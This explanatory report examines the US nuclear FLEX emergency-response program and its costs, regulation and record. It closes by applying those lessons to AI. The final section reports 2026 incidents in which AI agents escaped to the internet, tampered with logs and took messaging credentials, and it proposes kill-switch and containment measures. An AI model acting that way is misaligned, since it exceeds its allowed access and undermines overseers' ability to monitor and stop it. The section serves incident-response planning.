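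A plant must store its equipment so that no single external event could destroy the site's ability to carry out FLEX. It can put everything in one building as strong as its safety buildings, or use weaker buildings far enough apart that one event will not destroy them all. One company proposed a single bunker for each site, built for winds of 230 miles an hour. The industry's task force replied in the *FLEX Guidance Inquiry Form* (2012) that a single building should meet the plant's own design basis. Plants can also keep portable equipment outdoors if nothing nearby is likely to fall on it in an earthquake.

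A generator is useless if its plug does not fit, so plants install permanent points for the main water and power connections that work with both their own equipment and equipment from off site. Each point normally has an alternate elsewhere, which may take longer to use because workers may first have to unbolt a valve or remove a circuit breaker. Planners expect at least one of the two points to survive any hazard.

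The off-site equipment comes from two shared depots in Phoenix, Arizona, and Memphis, Tennessee, according to the NRC's *Environmental Assessment Supporting the Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events Final Rule* (2019). Either can send equipment to any plant in the country. The industry planned for depots that could supply four reactors at once, with a fifth set of equipment in case one was out of service, and set a target of 24 hours from a plant's request to the first delivery. A plant joins through a contract with the company that owns the pooled equipment. Sharing makes the third phase affordable, but it works only if no disaster hits more than a few reactors at once.

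Much of the work went into writing instructions. Staff continue to follow their symptom-based emergency procedures, which send them to separate FLEX guidelines when they need portable equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute asks for a lot of practical detail in these guidelines. Staff should know where to find the keys for locked valves, or the bolt cutters if the keys are missing. They should have headlamps, because the lighting may be off, and know which cabinet doors to open so that electronics do not overheat without ventilation. Exelon Generation's *Report of Full Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2018) shows that planners at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, had to write a procedure for propping open the battery-room doors and running fans, since batteries can give off hydrogen as they charge. They also had to make sure that nobody blocked the routes between the storage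 areas and the reactors.

A companion order requires US plants to have two sets of water-level instruments for each spent fuel pool, with power supplies that do not depend on the plant's own. During the Fukushima accident, officials had feared for days that the pool at Unit 4 had lost its water, although it had not. The NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2018) describes the three levels that the instruments must identify. At the highest, the normal cooling system can still run. At the next, there is enough water to shield a person standing beside the pool from radiation. At the lowest, water still covers the fuel, but staff should no longer put off adding more.

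### A long blackout at Wolf Creek

Wolf Creek is a plant in Kansas with one reactor. *Compliance Report for the Implementation of Order EA-12-049*, by the plant's vice president of engineering (McCoy, 2017), lists the changes the plant made for FLEX. These changes fit the general timetable that the industry uses for all plants. Suppose the reactor is at full power when the grid and every emergency generator fail.

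**The first hour.** Control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel goes on producing heat as radioactive material in it decays. This decay heat starts at about 6% of full power. The most important equipment at this stage is a steam-driven pump that feeds water to the steam generators, where the water boils and carries heat away. The Nuclear Energy Institute tells operators to make sure that such a system is working in the first 30 to 60 minutes, even if someone has to start it by hand. The pump draws on a large storage tank, so Wolf Creek welded a layer of plating around its tank and built a steel valve house that can withstand an earthquake and flying debris. It also fitted new seals to the reactor's main coolant pumps, because ordinary seals can leak badly when they lose cooling.

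Operators first try to restart a generator, but usually within about an hour they have to decide whether the blackout will be an extended one, because that determines how they treat the batteries. If they decide it will, they switch off everything they can spare and keep one set of essential instruments. A 2,000 ampere-hour battery lasts about five hours if the plant draws 400 amperes and roughly 13 if the draw is cut to 150, ignoring the way a battery's capacity changes with the load. For staffing, the industry assumes that no outside help arrives in the first six hours and that access is limited until the end of the first day.

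Later on the first day, a crew brings a portable generator out of one of Wolf Creek's two storage buildings, clears debris from the route if necessary, and connects it before the batteries run down. The generator powers the battery chargers and keeps the instruments working. The crew also sets up a portable pump in case the steam-driven one fails. Operators have to lower the pressure in the steam generators before using the portable pump, because it cannot push water in against full pressure. Wolf Creek added connections for supplying water to the steam generators, the reactor's cooling system and the spent fuel pool. Staff have satellite phones in case the telephones are out.

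A portable pump can do this job because decay heat falls quickly. In a reactor that produces 3,500 megawatts of heat at full power, decay heat an hour after shutdown is 1.3% of that, or about 45 megawatts. Heating and boiling a kilogram of cool water absorbs about 2.5 megajoules, so the reactor needs about 18 litres of water a second. After a day, decay heat is down to about 0.5% and the reactor needs only 7 litres a second, which a fire engine can easily supply. Cooling is therefore hardest in the first hours, before anyone has had time to connect portable equipment, and even FLEX depends on installed equipment for those hours.

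After 24 hours, planners expect nearly normal access to the site, and equipment from the depots should be arriving. Within 72 hours, outside organisations should be able to provide a continuous supply of fuel and water. The industry does not require detailed plans beyond that point. It also leaves out repair of the damaged plant, because nobody can know in advance what will be broken.

Wolf Creek's staff tested the required tasks against their time limits, and McCoy reports that the plant's smallest shift crew can carry them out.

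### What FLEX still assumes

FLEX is designed for a particular kind of damage, whatever the cause. The industry's guide lists the conditions that planners may assume in a plant's basic plan, and several of them did not hold at Fukushima.

| Assumption in the basic FLEX plan | What happened at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|
| The reactors shut down successfully | All three running reactors shut down |
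| The station batteries keep working | Units 1 and 2 lost direct current early, other units later |
| Protected switchgear and battery chargers keep working | The flood reached the electrical distribution system |
| No further failures occur during the event | Hydrogen explosions damaged equipment and cables |
| Everyone on site can help | Two workers died in a flooded basement |

The assumption that no staff will be injured is deliberate. Asked whether staffing plans should allow for injuries, the industry answered no in the *FLEX Guidance Inquiry Form*. Drills, however, do have to allow for time spent clearing debris.

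FLEX assumes that some equipment and staff remain available because planners need a basis for deciding what to buy. If they also removed the batteries, the switchgear and half the crew, they would soon reach a case that no plan could handle. The Nuclear Energy Institute accepts that no plan can cover every condition, but it expects alternate connections, hand-operated equipment and varied tools to help with damage worse than the basic plan assumes. That is reasonable, but FLEX replaced an open-ended list of causes with a fixed starting point, and a plant could begin an accident in a worse state.

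The standard for protecting the equipment has a similar problem, because the NRC requires protection only against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis. Under that standard, a storage building at Fukushima would have needed to survive a tsunami less than half as high as the real one. A US plant could therefore lose its portable equipment in the same flood that disabled its generators, unless it had stored some of it on higher ground. The depots give some protection, since a flood at a plant in Kansas would not reach the depot in Memphis, but their equipment arrives a day later.

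### Fixed or portable equipment

France put more of its effort into fixed equipment. In 2012, its nuclear safety authority told EDF, the company that runs all the country's power reactors, to build a "hardened safety core", a small set of systems that must keep working in events well beyond the original design basis, including an earthquake at least 50% stronger than the one the plant was designed for. Each reactor received another large diesel generator in its own reinforced building and an extra source of cooling water, and each site was to have a protected emergency centre. EDF also set up a rapid action force of about 300 people at four regional bases, who can bring pumps and generators to any French plant within 24 hours. Its trained crews can also help if the plant's own staff are hurt or exhausted.

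Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, brought in rules in July 2013 that existing reactors had to meet before they could restart. Plants had to reassess earthquakes and tsunamis, and many built sea walls and fitted watertight doors. Preparing for severe accidents, previously voluntary, became a legal duty. Each reactor needs two full sets of the main portable power and water equipment, plus spares, and sites must be able to manage for seven days without outside supplies. The rules also require a separate fixed facility with its own control room, power and water, for staff to use if an aircraft crash or a terrorist attack destroys the main controls. Operators had extra time to build this facility.

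Fixed equipment is faster to start. A generator that is already wired in can start from a switch, while a portable one needs a crew, a clear road and enough time. *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategy for Nuclear Safety*, a review of research on FLEX, points out that equipment connected too late does no good, and that manual work around the plant brings a higher risk of human error than control from the main control room. But fixed equipment has a design basis of its own, because somebody has to decide in advance how large an earthquake or flood it should survive. If an event exceeds that too, staff cannot move the equipment. Portable equipment can come from somewhere the disaster did not reach, and staff can use it for a purpose that nobody planned.

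Plant ownership and deadlines also influenced the choice. EDF runs a fleet of similar reactors, so it could repeat much the same design at each site. US plants have many owners and many designs, and the NRC wanted all of them ready by the end of 2016, which favoured equipment that a plant could buy and store. Wolf Creek finished in November 2016. Peach Bottom's second reactor followed a year later, under a provision that let the NRC relax the deadline for good cause. EDF's last reinforced generator entered service in about 2021, and until then French plants relied on smaller temporary generators and the rapid action force.

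## What did the nuclear reforms cost, and how was the spending justified?

Portable pumps and generators are cheap by nuclear standards and made up only a small part of what US plants spent on FLEX. An appendix to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* (2016) estimates the industry's one-time cost of complying with order EA-12-049 at about $1.6 billion in 2013 dollars, or $24 million for an average site.

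| What the money paid for | Industry total | Average per site |
|---|---|---|
| Portable equipment on site and the connections for it | $450 million | $6.9 million |
| Storage buildings and staging areas | $440 million | $6.8 million |
| Changes to installed equipment, such as protected water tanks | $270 million | $4.2 million |
| Supporting work, such as fuel connections and better lighting | $150 million | $2.3 million |
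| Off-site equipment, including the two depots | $130 million | $2.0 million |
| Plans, procedures and initial training | $130 million | $2.0 million |

The portable equipment cost about $70 million across all the sites. The buildings to store it cost about $380 million, and most of the remaining spending in the table's first row went on pipes, cables and connection points. A budget for only the pumps and generators would have covered less than a twentieth of the total.

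The depots in Phoenix and Memphis were cheap by comparison. Their ten sets of equipment cost $54 million, half of it for 30 large generators at $900,000 each. Hiring, training and fitting out the warehouses added $18 million. Split among the 62 sites, the total came to about $1.15 million each. Buying every site its own set, at about $5.4 million per set, would have cost some $335 million.

Upkeep costs about $22 million a year, or roughly $360,000 per site. The depots account for $9 million of that, nearly all of it for maintenance. The plants spend the other $13 million or so, more than half of it on training. The NRC also gives a lower figure of $9.9 million a year, apparently because it averages the cost over some 65 years, and most of today's plants will have closed by the end of that period.

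The agency put its own costs under the order at $2.1 million, for licensing and inspection. That is about a thousandth of the industry's costs, and the figure excludes some of the work that followed Fukushima.

All these figures are estimates. NRC staff sampled the plans that plants had submitted by early 2013, built a model site for each type of reactor, priced its parts and scaled the results up to the whole industry. The companion order on spent fuel pool instruments added about $250 million, and voluntary industry work brought the one-time total to $1.9 billion. The head of the Nuclear Energy Institute gave a figure of more than $4 billion for equipment added to protect against events beyond the design basis, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. Her figure probably includes work that the NRC's estimate left out, such as the containment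 vents that a 2013 order required at some reactors.

The American figures are a poor guide to the cost of the French and Japanese reforms, which involved much heavier construction. A total for either country would therefore cover far more than emergency response. American plants also kept selling electricity while they bought their pumps, whereas Japanese plants could not sell any while they waited to restart.

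### The backfit test and its exception

A backfit is a new requirement that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already licensed. Under the Backfit Rule, the NRC normally has to show through analysis that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. A measure with a small benefit therefore fails, even if the benefit is worth more than the measure costs.

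The main exception is for measures needed to provide adequate protection, the minimum level of safety a plant must have to operate. The NRC does not have to weigh the costs of these measures. But "adequate protection" has no numerical definition, and the agency presumes that a plant that follows the existing rules already provides it. According to an industry comment cited in the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* (2016), overcoming that presumption requires significant new information or a showing that the rules miss a significant safety issue.

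In March 2012 the Commission, which heads the agency, decided that Fukushima had met this standard. It issued Order EA-12-049 as necessary for adequate protection, so nobody had to show that the benefits of FLEX justified its $1.6 billion cost.

The Commission justified the order for spent fuel instruments, EA-12-051, differently. It said the instruments would give greater assurance of protection, which is a weaker claim than saying that plants were inadequate without them. When the Commission applied this order to two reactors under construction at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, it exempted itself from the backfit requirements.

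### Why the cost test struggles with rare accidents

A cost-benefit test multiplies the loss that a measure would avert by the chance of the accident. If nobody knows the chance, an analyst can turn the sum around and ask how likely the accident would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

break-even yearly probability = yearly cost of the measure ÷ loss it would avert

FLEX costs an average site about $2.4 million a year, based on the NRC's figures. This assumes that the plant runs for another 25 years, close to the 24 and 26 years that the agency assumed for the two main reactor types. At a discount rate of 7%, one of the two that the agency uses, the $24 million up-front cost is equivalent to about $2.06 million a year, and upkeep adds $360,000 a year.

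The loss from a severe accident has to be assumed. If an accident would cost $100 billion and FLEX would certainly prevent it, the break-even probability is $2.4 million ÷ $100 billion, or about 1 in 40,000 a year. If FLEX would work only half the time, the expected loss averted falls to $50 billion and the break-even probability doubles to about 1 in 20,000. With a loss of $10 billion and FLEX always working, the break-even probability is about 1 in 4,000.

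Analysts cannot tell from operating experience whether a plant's yearly chance of an accident is below 1 in 40,000. To be 95% confident that it is, they would need about 120,000 site-years without an accident, or 2,000 years at sixty sites. If the yearly chance were 1 in 40,000, the probability of seeing no accident in that time would be (1 − 1/40,000)^120,000, or about 5%.

Engineers can instead model the chance of an accident, but their models need estimates of how often extreme floods and earthquakes happen, and Fukushima had just cast doubt on those estimates. If engineers expect the accident once in 100,000 years, the outer limit of the design basis, a $100 billion loss averages $1 million a year and FLEX fails the test. If the accident is actually ten times as likely, the loss averages $10 million a year and FLEX passes easily.

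The break-even figure makes the question easier, though it doesn't remove this uncertainty. Analysts only have to judge whether a long blackout could plausibly be more likely than 1 in 40,000 a year, rather than estimate its probability. After Fukushima, that would have been hard to rule out. But the method is easy to abuse, since a large enough assumed loss will justify almost any purchase. It also double-counts benefits if analysts give two safety measures full credit for preventing the same accident.

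### What the 2016 draft would have required

Orders bind only the companies that receive them, so the NRC set out to write FLEX into its general regulations, which would also cover future plants. It narrowed the proposal early on because of the backfit test. In 2015 the Commission decided to keep plants' guidelines for handling melting fuel voluntary. Staff then dropped a requirement that plants be able to estimate radiation doses from several damaged reactors at once, after a commenter objected that the agency had not justified it.

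In December 2016, McCree sent the commissioners the staff's version of the rule, *Draft Final Rule*. Its most expensive part concerned floods and earthquakes. In March 2012 the NRC had told plants to re-estimate both hazards with current methods, and many of the new estimates exceeded the old design basis. Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* quotes the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, as saying that about two-thirds of US plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new flood level for intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the old one.

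The draft would have made plants address these new estimates, either by adapting FLEX or by preparing a separate response to the particular flood or earthquake. The NRC expected this version to cost the industry about $93.8 million upfront, or $1.7 million per site, and $1.2 million a year after that. The agency would have spent another $34 million, mainly on reviewing plants' submissions.

### The vote of January 2019

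The draft waited more than two years for a decision, and two of the five commissioners who voted on it had joined after it arrived. On 24 January 2019 the three Republicans, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, outvoted the two Democrats, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns. They kept the requirements of the two 2012 orders and removed most of what the staff had added:

- the duty to prepare for the new flood and earthquake estimates, and to protect FLEX equipment against them
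- separate requirements for staffing and communications
- requirements for drills or exercises
- detailed standards for training and qualifying staff
- a requirement to combine FLEX with the plant's other emergency procedures in one integrated response

The one-time cost to industry fell to about $7.2 million, or $110,000 per site. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Addenda* (2018), this would cover plants' work to read the rule, compare it with their existing practices and update their paperwork. The agency counted the money already spent on FLEX as a sunk cost, so the figure excludes the cost of building the capacity behind the rule.

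Most of the deleted items remain in the NRC's guidance, which describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule. For example, the guidance still includes drills at least every eight years. But because the rule itself does not require drills, a plant may propose a different way to comply.

### The majority's case

The three commissioners in the majority wrote that they "did not arrive at this result lightly". *Staff Requirements*, by the Commission's secretary (Vietti-Cook, 2019), explains their reasoning on staffing, training, drills and the other matters already in guidance. They held that the 2012 orders were sufficient for adequate protection and that no new information had changed that. Any addition therefore had to pass the ordinary test, and they found no basis for saying that turning guidance into law would make plants substantially safer. By then every operating plant had complied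 with the FLEX order, and NRC inspectors had checked most of them. Staff had also prepared no backfit analysis for the drills, the training standards or the integrated response.

On floods and earthquakes, the majority argued that current methods set the level of protection for a new plant and include deliberate margins for error, so a high result does not prove that an old plant is unsafe. The NRC could still examine each plant's new estimates and change, suspend or revoke its licence if necessary. A general rule would have applied the same duty to every site, including those where the extra protection might achieve little.

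This argument is serious because the Backfit Rule would have little effect if staff could avoid it by adding requirements to a popular safety rule, and because a plant-by-plant review can direct money to the sites with the worst floods.

### The dissenters' case

Baran thought the majority had missed the purpose of the FLEX equipment. In a letter to two senators that the NRC (2019) released, he wrote that the equipment has to work when a plant needs it, so plants must protect it from natural hazards that engineers can already predict. Plants also need enough staff, working communications and regular practice. The final rule let them prepare for floods using estimates that were mostly decades old, while climate change was altering the hazard. He accepted that the NRC could order changes at individual plants but said nobody had meant those orders to replace a general standard.

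He also called the decision "a complete U-turn", because the Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found the updated standards necessary for adequate protection. He added that no public comment had questioned the need to protect the equipment from the new hazards. The NRC's summary of the comments is consistent with this, describing requests to move the requirement to another paragraph and make it more flexible, but none to delete it.

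Burns wrote that Fukushima was "a direct result of the operator and regulator failing to take action" on new scientific knowledge about natural hazards, especially floods. American plants had now collected this kind of knowledge, but the rule did not require them to use it. He thought it would be hard to convince others that the agency had learned the lessons of the accident well.

### What the two sides disagreed about

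Much of the dispute is over how to interpret a Commission decision from March 2015. Staff had asked the Commission to affirm that plants must address the new flood estimates in their FLEX strategies, and that adequate protection depended on it. In 2016 the staff interpreted the Commission's answer as a yes. They concluded that the duty was already part of the 2012 order, so it was not a new backfit and needed no cost analysis. But according to the revised NRC assessment that accompanied the 2019 decision, the Commission had told staff to continue the work without ever affirming that adequate protection depended on it. ExchangeMonitor reports that the majority also said the agency should not use internal memoranda of this kind to impose duties on plants.

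The majority is probably right on the narrow legal point, since an agency should state a binding duty openly and give its reasons. On safety, the dissenters' case seems stronger. The Commission had required FLEX because plants might face hazards larger than their designers expected, but the final rule protects the equipment only against hazards of the expected size. In 2012 the commissioners used the adequate protection standard to require FLEX without a cost test. In 2019 the majority held that the 2012 orders had already secured adequate protection, so any further requirement had to pass a cost test.

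Nobody had run that test on the flood and earthquake duty, but the break-even formula gives a rough answer. The draft's one-time cost to industry and the regulator was about $128 million, or $2.3 million for each of 55 operating sites. Using the same 25 years, 7% rate and $100 billion loss as before, and including yearly costs, each site's cost comes to about $220,000 a year, which gives a break-even probability of about 1 in 450,000. That probability covers only accidents in which a flood or earthquake exceeds the old design basis and disables FLEX equipment that the new rule would have saved. The duty would have added almost no protection at a plant whose new estimates were no higher than the old ones, but at a plant like Palisades, with a flood estimate 25 feet above the original, the probability of such an accident could easily exceed 1 in 450,000.

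## Have the nuclear reforms worked?

No flood of that size has hit Palisades, and no US plant appears to have lost all alternating-current power and its normal source of cooling water together since the industry introduced FLEX. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from inspections, equipment tests, risk models and one storm that came fairly close. It suggests that FLEX makes a long blackout safer, but nobody knows by how much.

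*FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022) covers records from 99 US reactors up to about 2019, compiled for an association of plant owners. In those years, the plants used their portable equipment "for testing and maintenance purposes only".

### The storm at Duane Arnold

In August 2020 a derecho, a long line of violent thunderstorm winds, cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid. Operators took about 25 hours to restore off-site power to the safety systems, according to the NRC. The plant's emergency systems kept working, so it never had a station blackout and did not need FLEX. But it had no extra generator for a blackout, and its cooling-water intake was vulnerable to storm debris.

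The NRC then estimated how likely the event had been to lead to fuel damage. In this kind of analysis, staff take the event as given and calculate the chance that enough of the remaining defences would also have failed. They put it at 8 in 10,000, or 0.08%. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted in the campaign group Beyond Nuclear's *Fukushima 10 years later*, put it at nearly 1% without counting FLEX. On those numbers, FLEX lowered the risk more than tenfold. Lyman is a frequent critic of the NRC and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefit. The NRC also concluded that FLEX had significantly reduced the risk.

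About 35% of the remaining risk came from one sequence, in which both emergency generators and both high-pressure cooling systems fail and operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes. A crew could hardly fetch and connect a portable generator in that time.

### What inspectors found

Between 2015 and 2019, NRC inspectors checked the new arrangements at 60 sites. The NRC's *Temporary Instruction (TI) 2515/191 Summary of Findings* lists 13 findings at 10 of those sites. All 13 were Green, the lowest of the agency's four grades of significance. The Waterford plant in Louisiana also received a formal notice of violation for one of them, because it had not kept its spare generator available.

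Many of the faults were mundane. LaSalle, in Illinois, did not have enough cable for one of the routes it planned to use. Cooper, in Nebraska, kept its satellite phones where they might not have survived. Beaver Valley and Indian Point had not made sure that their portable diesel equipment would work across the required range of temperatures.

Two findings were closer to what went wrong at Fukushima. Arkansas Nuclear One had not shown that a generator connection would be reliable after high winds, and Waterford had not considered that flooding inside the plant could disable a pump meant to cool the core. In both cases, the same event could make FLEX necessary and disable part of it.

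A serious fault in blackout equipment may still be graded Green, because the NRC grades faults largely by how much they add to a plant's overall risk, and long blackouts are rare. The count of 13 also omits some defects. At Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, two spare pumps contained oil rated down to 1°F, although the site had to prepare for −9°F. The NRC's *Temporary Instruction (TI) 2515/191 Cross Regional Panel Meeting Summary* describes the problem, but the list of findings has no entry for that plant.

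FLEX equipment still seems to have been in better condition at the start than the equipment plants bought after the 2001 attacks. NRC inspectors checked the older equipment in spring 2011, just after Fukushima. They judged that the plants could still cope, but some pumps did not run when tested and some equipment was missing. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of FLEX, because inspectors saw it when it was new and its owners were expecting them, while the older equipment had been in storage for years.

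### How often the equipment fails

Degonish's figures come almost entirely from routine tests.

| Portable equipment | Failed starts | Attempted starts | Estimated chance of failing to start | Estimated chance of failing per hour of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 67 | 1,549 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Diesel-driven pumps | 75 | 2,236 | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Gas-turbine generators | 7 | 226 | 3.3% | 1.9% |
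| Electric high-pressure and transfer pumps | 3 | 475 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Air compressors | 6 | 263 | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The NRC noted that most of the failure probabilities in an earlier version of this analysis were higher than those for similar installed equipment. An installed emergency generator typically fails to start in well under 1% of attempts.

Failures while running matter more in a long blackout. If a portable diesel generator keeps failing at the measured rate of 1.03% an hour, the chance that it starts and then runs for a full day is

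0.9565 × e^(−0.0103 × 24) ≈ 75%

The same calculation gives about 67% for a diesel-driven pump. With a spare generator, the chance that at least one gets through the day rises to about 94% if the two fail independently. But the spare adds almost nothing if both contain the wrong oil for a cold night.

These estimates could be too high or too low. The 180 diesel generators in the data ran for a total of 937 hours, or about five hours each, so nobody has measured how they behave in their twentieth continuous hour. But some of the failures probably happened because the equipment was new. Degonish also counted a failed start even when the cause was a switch in the wrong position, which staff could have corrected at once. In early data, EPRI (2017), the power industry's research institute, found that equipment at the shared depots accounted for most failure reports, and that one unusual type dominated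 them.

A portable generator can be worth having even if it is less reliable than an installed one. In the earlier example, two generators in the same room both failed 0.14% of the time. Adding a portable generator that fails a quarter of the time, stored where the shared cause cannot reach it, lowers the chance of losing all power to about 0.035%. A third installed generator in that room would lower it only to 0.10%.

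### What the risk models add

In *Risk-Informed ATF and FLEX Analysis for an Enhanced Resilient BWR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added FLEX (portable generators, pumps and the crew's actions) to a model of a typical boiling water reactor. In the model, the yearly chance of a loss of off-site power leading to core damage fell by 15%, from 1.71 to 1.45 in a million. FLEX cut the risk by 31% for outages caused by weather, but by only 9% for grid failures, 6% for faults in the switchyard and almost nothing for faults inside the plant.

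Their simulations show how much the timing matters. If neither of the reactor's high-pressure cooling systems works in a blackout, core damage begins after about an hour and a quarter. If one of them runs for four hours, the crew has nearly seven hours before damage begins.

A 15% reduction is much smaller than the tenfold one at Duane Arnold. The Duane Arnold analysis started from a day-long outage at a plant with no extra blackout generator, so FLEX had time to work and provided backup the plant lacked. Ma and colleagues averaged over all kinds of outage at a generic plant. The two analyses may also have been based on different assumptions about the crew.

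The 15% probably understates FLEX's value, because the four causes in the model don't include earthquakes or floods that also wreck the plant's own equipment, which are the main reason the industry bought FLEX. Counting only the modelled outages, and with the $100 billion loss assumed earlier, the reduction is worth about $26,000 a year per reactor, far less than the cost of about $2.4 million a year for an average site. In their own trial calculation for a different type of reactor, Ma and colleagues found that the benefits would exceed the costs over 20 years, but they also considered effects on plant revenue and running costs.

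The weakest part of all these models is how they estimate human performance. FLEX consists largely of manual work, and the NRC acknowledges that existing methods are poor at estimating how often people make mistakes when moving and connecting portable equipment. Many of those methods assume that nobody can do the work. At the other extreme, in separate NRC modelling, pumping in water with FLEX prevented core damage in every loss-of-power scenario that included it. That is good evidence that the pumps are big enough, but little evidence that a crew would connect them in time.

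Suppose a plant has a 94% chance that at least one generator runs for the day. If the crew has a 90% chance of connecting it in time, the plan works about 84% of the time, but if the crew's chance is 50%, the plan works 47% of the time. The crew's performance is much more uncertain than the generators'. Shah, Kim and colleagues (2023) treat the deployment time as uncertain because it varies with the type of accident, where water goes in, the state of the batteries and what staff do. Ma and colleagues also simulated how long each step takes, but regard that work as a proof of concept.

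### Criticisms and replies

The Union of Concerned Scientists objects most to the 2019 decision to let plants protect FLEX equipment against only the old hazard estimates. In *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019), it points out that the NRC's own post-Fukushima task force had recommended strengthening plants where the new estimates made it necessary. Defenders can cite the majority's argument for plant-by-plant orders. They can also reply that crews have time to move equipment before a hurricane, but this second argument is much weaker for an earthquake, or for the sudden local rain behind the new flood estimate at Palisades.

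Critics also doubt that tired, frightened people would carry out the plan. Timed walk-throughs like Wolf Creek's show that a small crew can do the tasks, but in better conditions than a disaster would bring. The instructions add to the difficulty. *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategy for Nuclear Safety* describes a "large scatter" among the guides for emergencies, severe accidents, extensive damage and FLEX, and calls for plants to integrate them. US emergency procedures do direct staff to the FLEX guides, which partly solves the problem.

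Plants may maintain their emergency equipment less carefully as memories of Fukushima fade. In 2024, NRC inspectors at Peach Bottom found that staff had not followed the procedure for storing a pump meant for use after extensive damage. The inspectors linked the lapse to training. The industry also lets plants change how much maintenance they do and how often. The association's bulletin, *EB 16-17, Revision 1*, explains that the first schedules were conservative and that plants can adjust them as they gain experience.

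Longer gaps between tests are sensible if the experience is good, but they also give faults more time to develop. Suppose a generator tested every six months fails to start 4.35% of the time, all because of faults that build up steadily in storage. Testing it once a year would raise that to about 8.5%. The main safeguard is that routine inspections now include FLEX checks (NRC, 2020). The Peach Bottom finding suggests that inspectors are still carrying them out.

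The last worry is complacency. Idaho National Laboratory's *Utilizing FLEX Equipment for O&M Cost Reduction in Nuclear Power Plants* proposes using the equipment in normal operation, since it stands idle most of the time. Regular use would expose faults and give crews practice. But if a plant cites its portable generator as a reason to keep an installed one out of service for longer, it gives up some of the safety that FLEX added. The NRC can limit this by using measured failure rates when it decides how much credit to allow for portable equipment.

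### The rule in 2026

The FLEX requirements are now in the regulation 10 CFR 50.155. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and in July 2026 the agency proposed a large package of changes. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* does not include 10 CFR 50.155 among its major provisions. It says that its new definitions would not change the treatment of beyond-design-basis events that a regulation specifically addresses, such as station blackout. Existing plants therefore look likely to keep their FLEX duties under this package.

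For new designs, the proposal goes back to sorting events by how likely they seem. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews the draft guidance in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Under that guidance, an initiating event belongs in the design basis if it is expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. Events rarer than that, down to once in a million reactor-years, count as beyond the design basis. Anything rarer still is "non-credible", and designers can leave it out unless another regulation covers it. Existing plants could choose to adopt the same definitions.

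The draft allows for uncertainty by using the upper end of a 95% confidence range. An event with a best estimate of once in two million years would still count if the upper end were once in 500,000 years. But that range includes only the uncertainty that analysts know how to model, and FLEX exists because such models can be badly wrong. The committee, which advises the NRC independently, supports the overall approach but warns that removing detailed requirements could create new vulnerabilities. It also warns that the blackout rules grew out of experience with water-cooled reactors and may not be enough for other designs.

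The NRC has separately proposed letting some regulations expire on 8 January 2027, including one on designing reactors to withstand aircraft crashes, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. Future regulations would expire within five years unless the agency renewed them. Five years is a poor test of a rule about rare disasters, because that period is likely to pass without one whether or not plants need the rule.

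Palisades and Duane Arnold closed, and their owners have since set out to reopen them. A plant that has permanently removed its fuel from the reactor no longer has to maintain FLEX for cooling the core, so reopening one requires restoring the equipment, the off-site contracts and a trained crew. These projects will show whether a plant can rebuild its response capacity after giving it up, but not whether that capacity works in a disaster.

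### How much a quiet record can prove

A plant's readiness for a blackout is easier to measure than the likelihood of a blackout, because the plant can rehearse its response without waiting for one to happen. If 60 sites each held one full, unannounced drill and all succeeded, analysts could be 95% confident that the average chance of failure under those conditions was below about 5%. With a 5% chance of failure, 60 successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

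The public record for FLEX offers less evidence than that. It is mostly short runs of single machines, inspections of stores and paperwork, and timed tasks, and the 2019 rule does not require drills. Even 60 perfect drills would leave out some of what made Fukushima so hard, such as explosions, crew deaths and damage nobody had planned for. They also wouldn't test a disaster in which several plants needed the same depots at once.

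## Which parts of the nuclear approach carry over to AI?

US plants planned FLEX around what had to keep working in any disaster. AI developers could plan the same way if a few actions would help in almost any failure, and the incidents of summer 2026 suggest that a few would. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California congressman who has proposed a law on AI kill switches, calls the OpenAI and Anthropic cases "markedly different". OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's had access because an outside company had wrongly provided it. But anyone who caught either incident in progress would have needed to do much the same things: end the runs, cut the agents off from the internet, cancel any passwords and keys they had taken, and find out what they had done.

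### Four functions

Those tasks suggest a short list of functions to preserve whatever the cause:

- Stop the system acting.
- Limit what it can reach.
- Keep trustworthy records and communications.
- Restore essential services safely.

The grouping is an inference, but most of its parts already appear in plans or draft laws. According to the technology news site TechTarget, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced in July 2026, would require that certain powerful systems can be throttled, suspended and shut down. Gruetzemacher recommends sandboxes and divided networks to limit what a system can reach. Detailed permission rules for AI agents came third for importance in the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues.

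Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends forensic tools for tracing a crisis to its cause, and emergency communication channels between decision-makers. The July incident suggests that responders must also protect their records and communications while an incident is under way. Agents tried to tamper with logs, and OpenAI says they obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. If staff had planned their response on that platform, the agents might have been able to read the plan.

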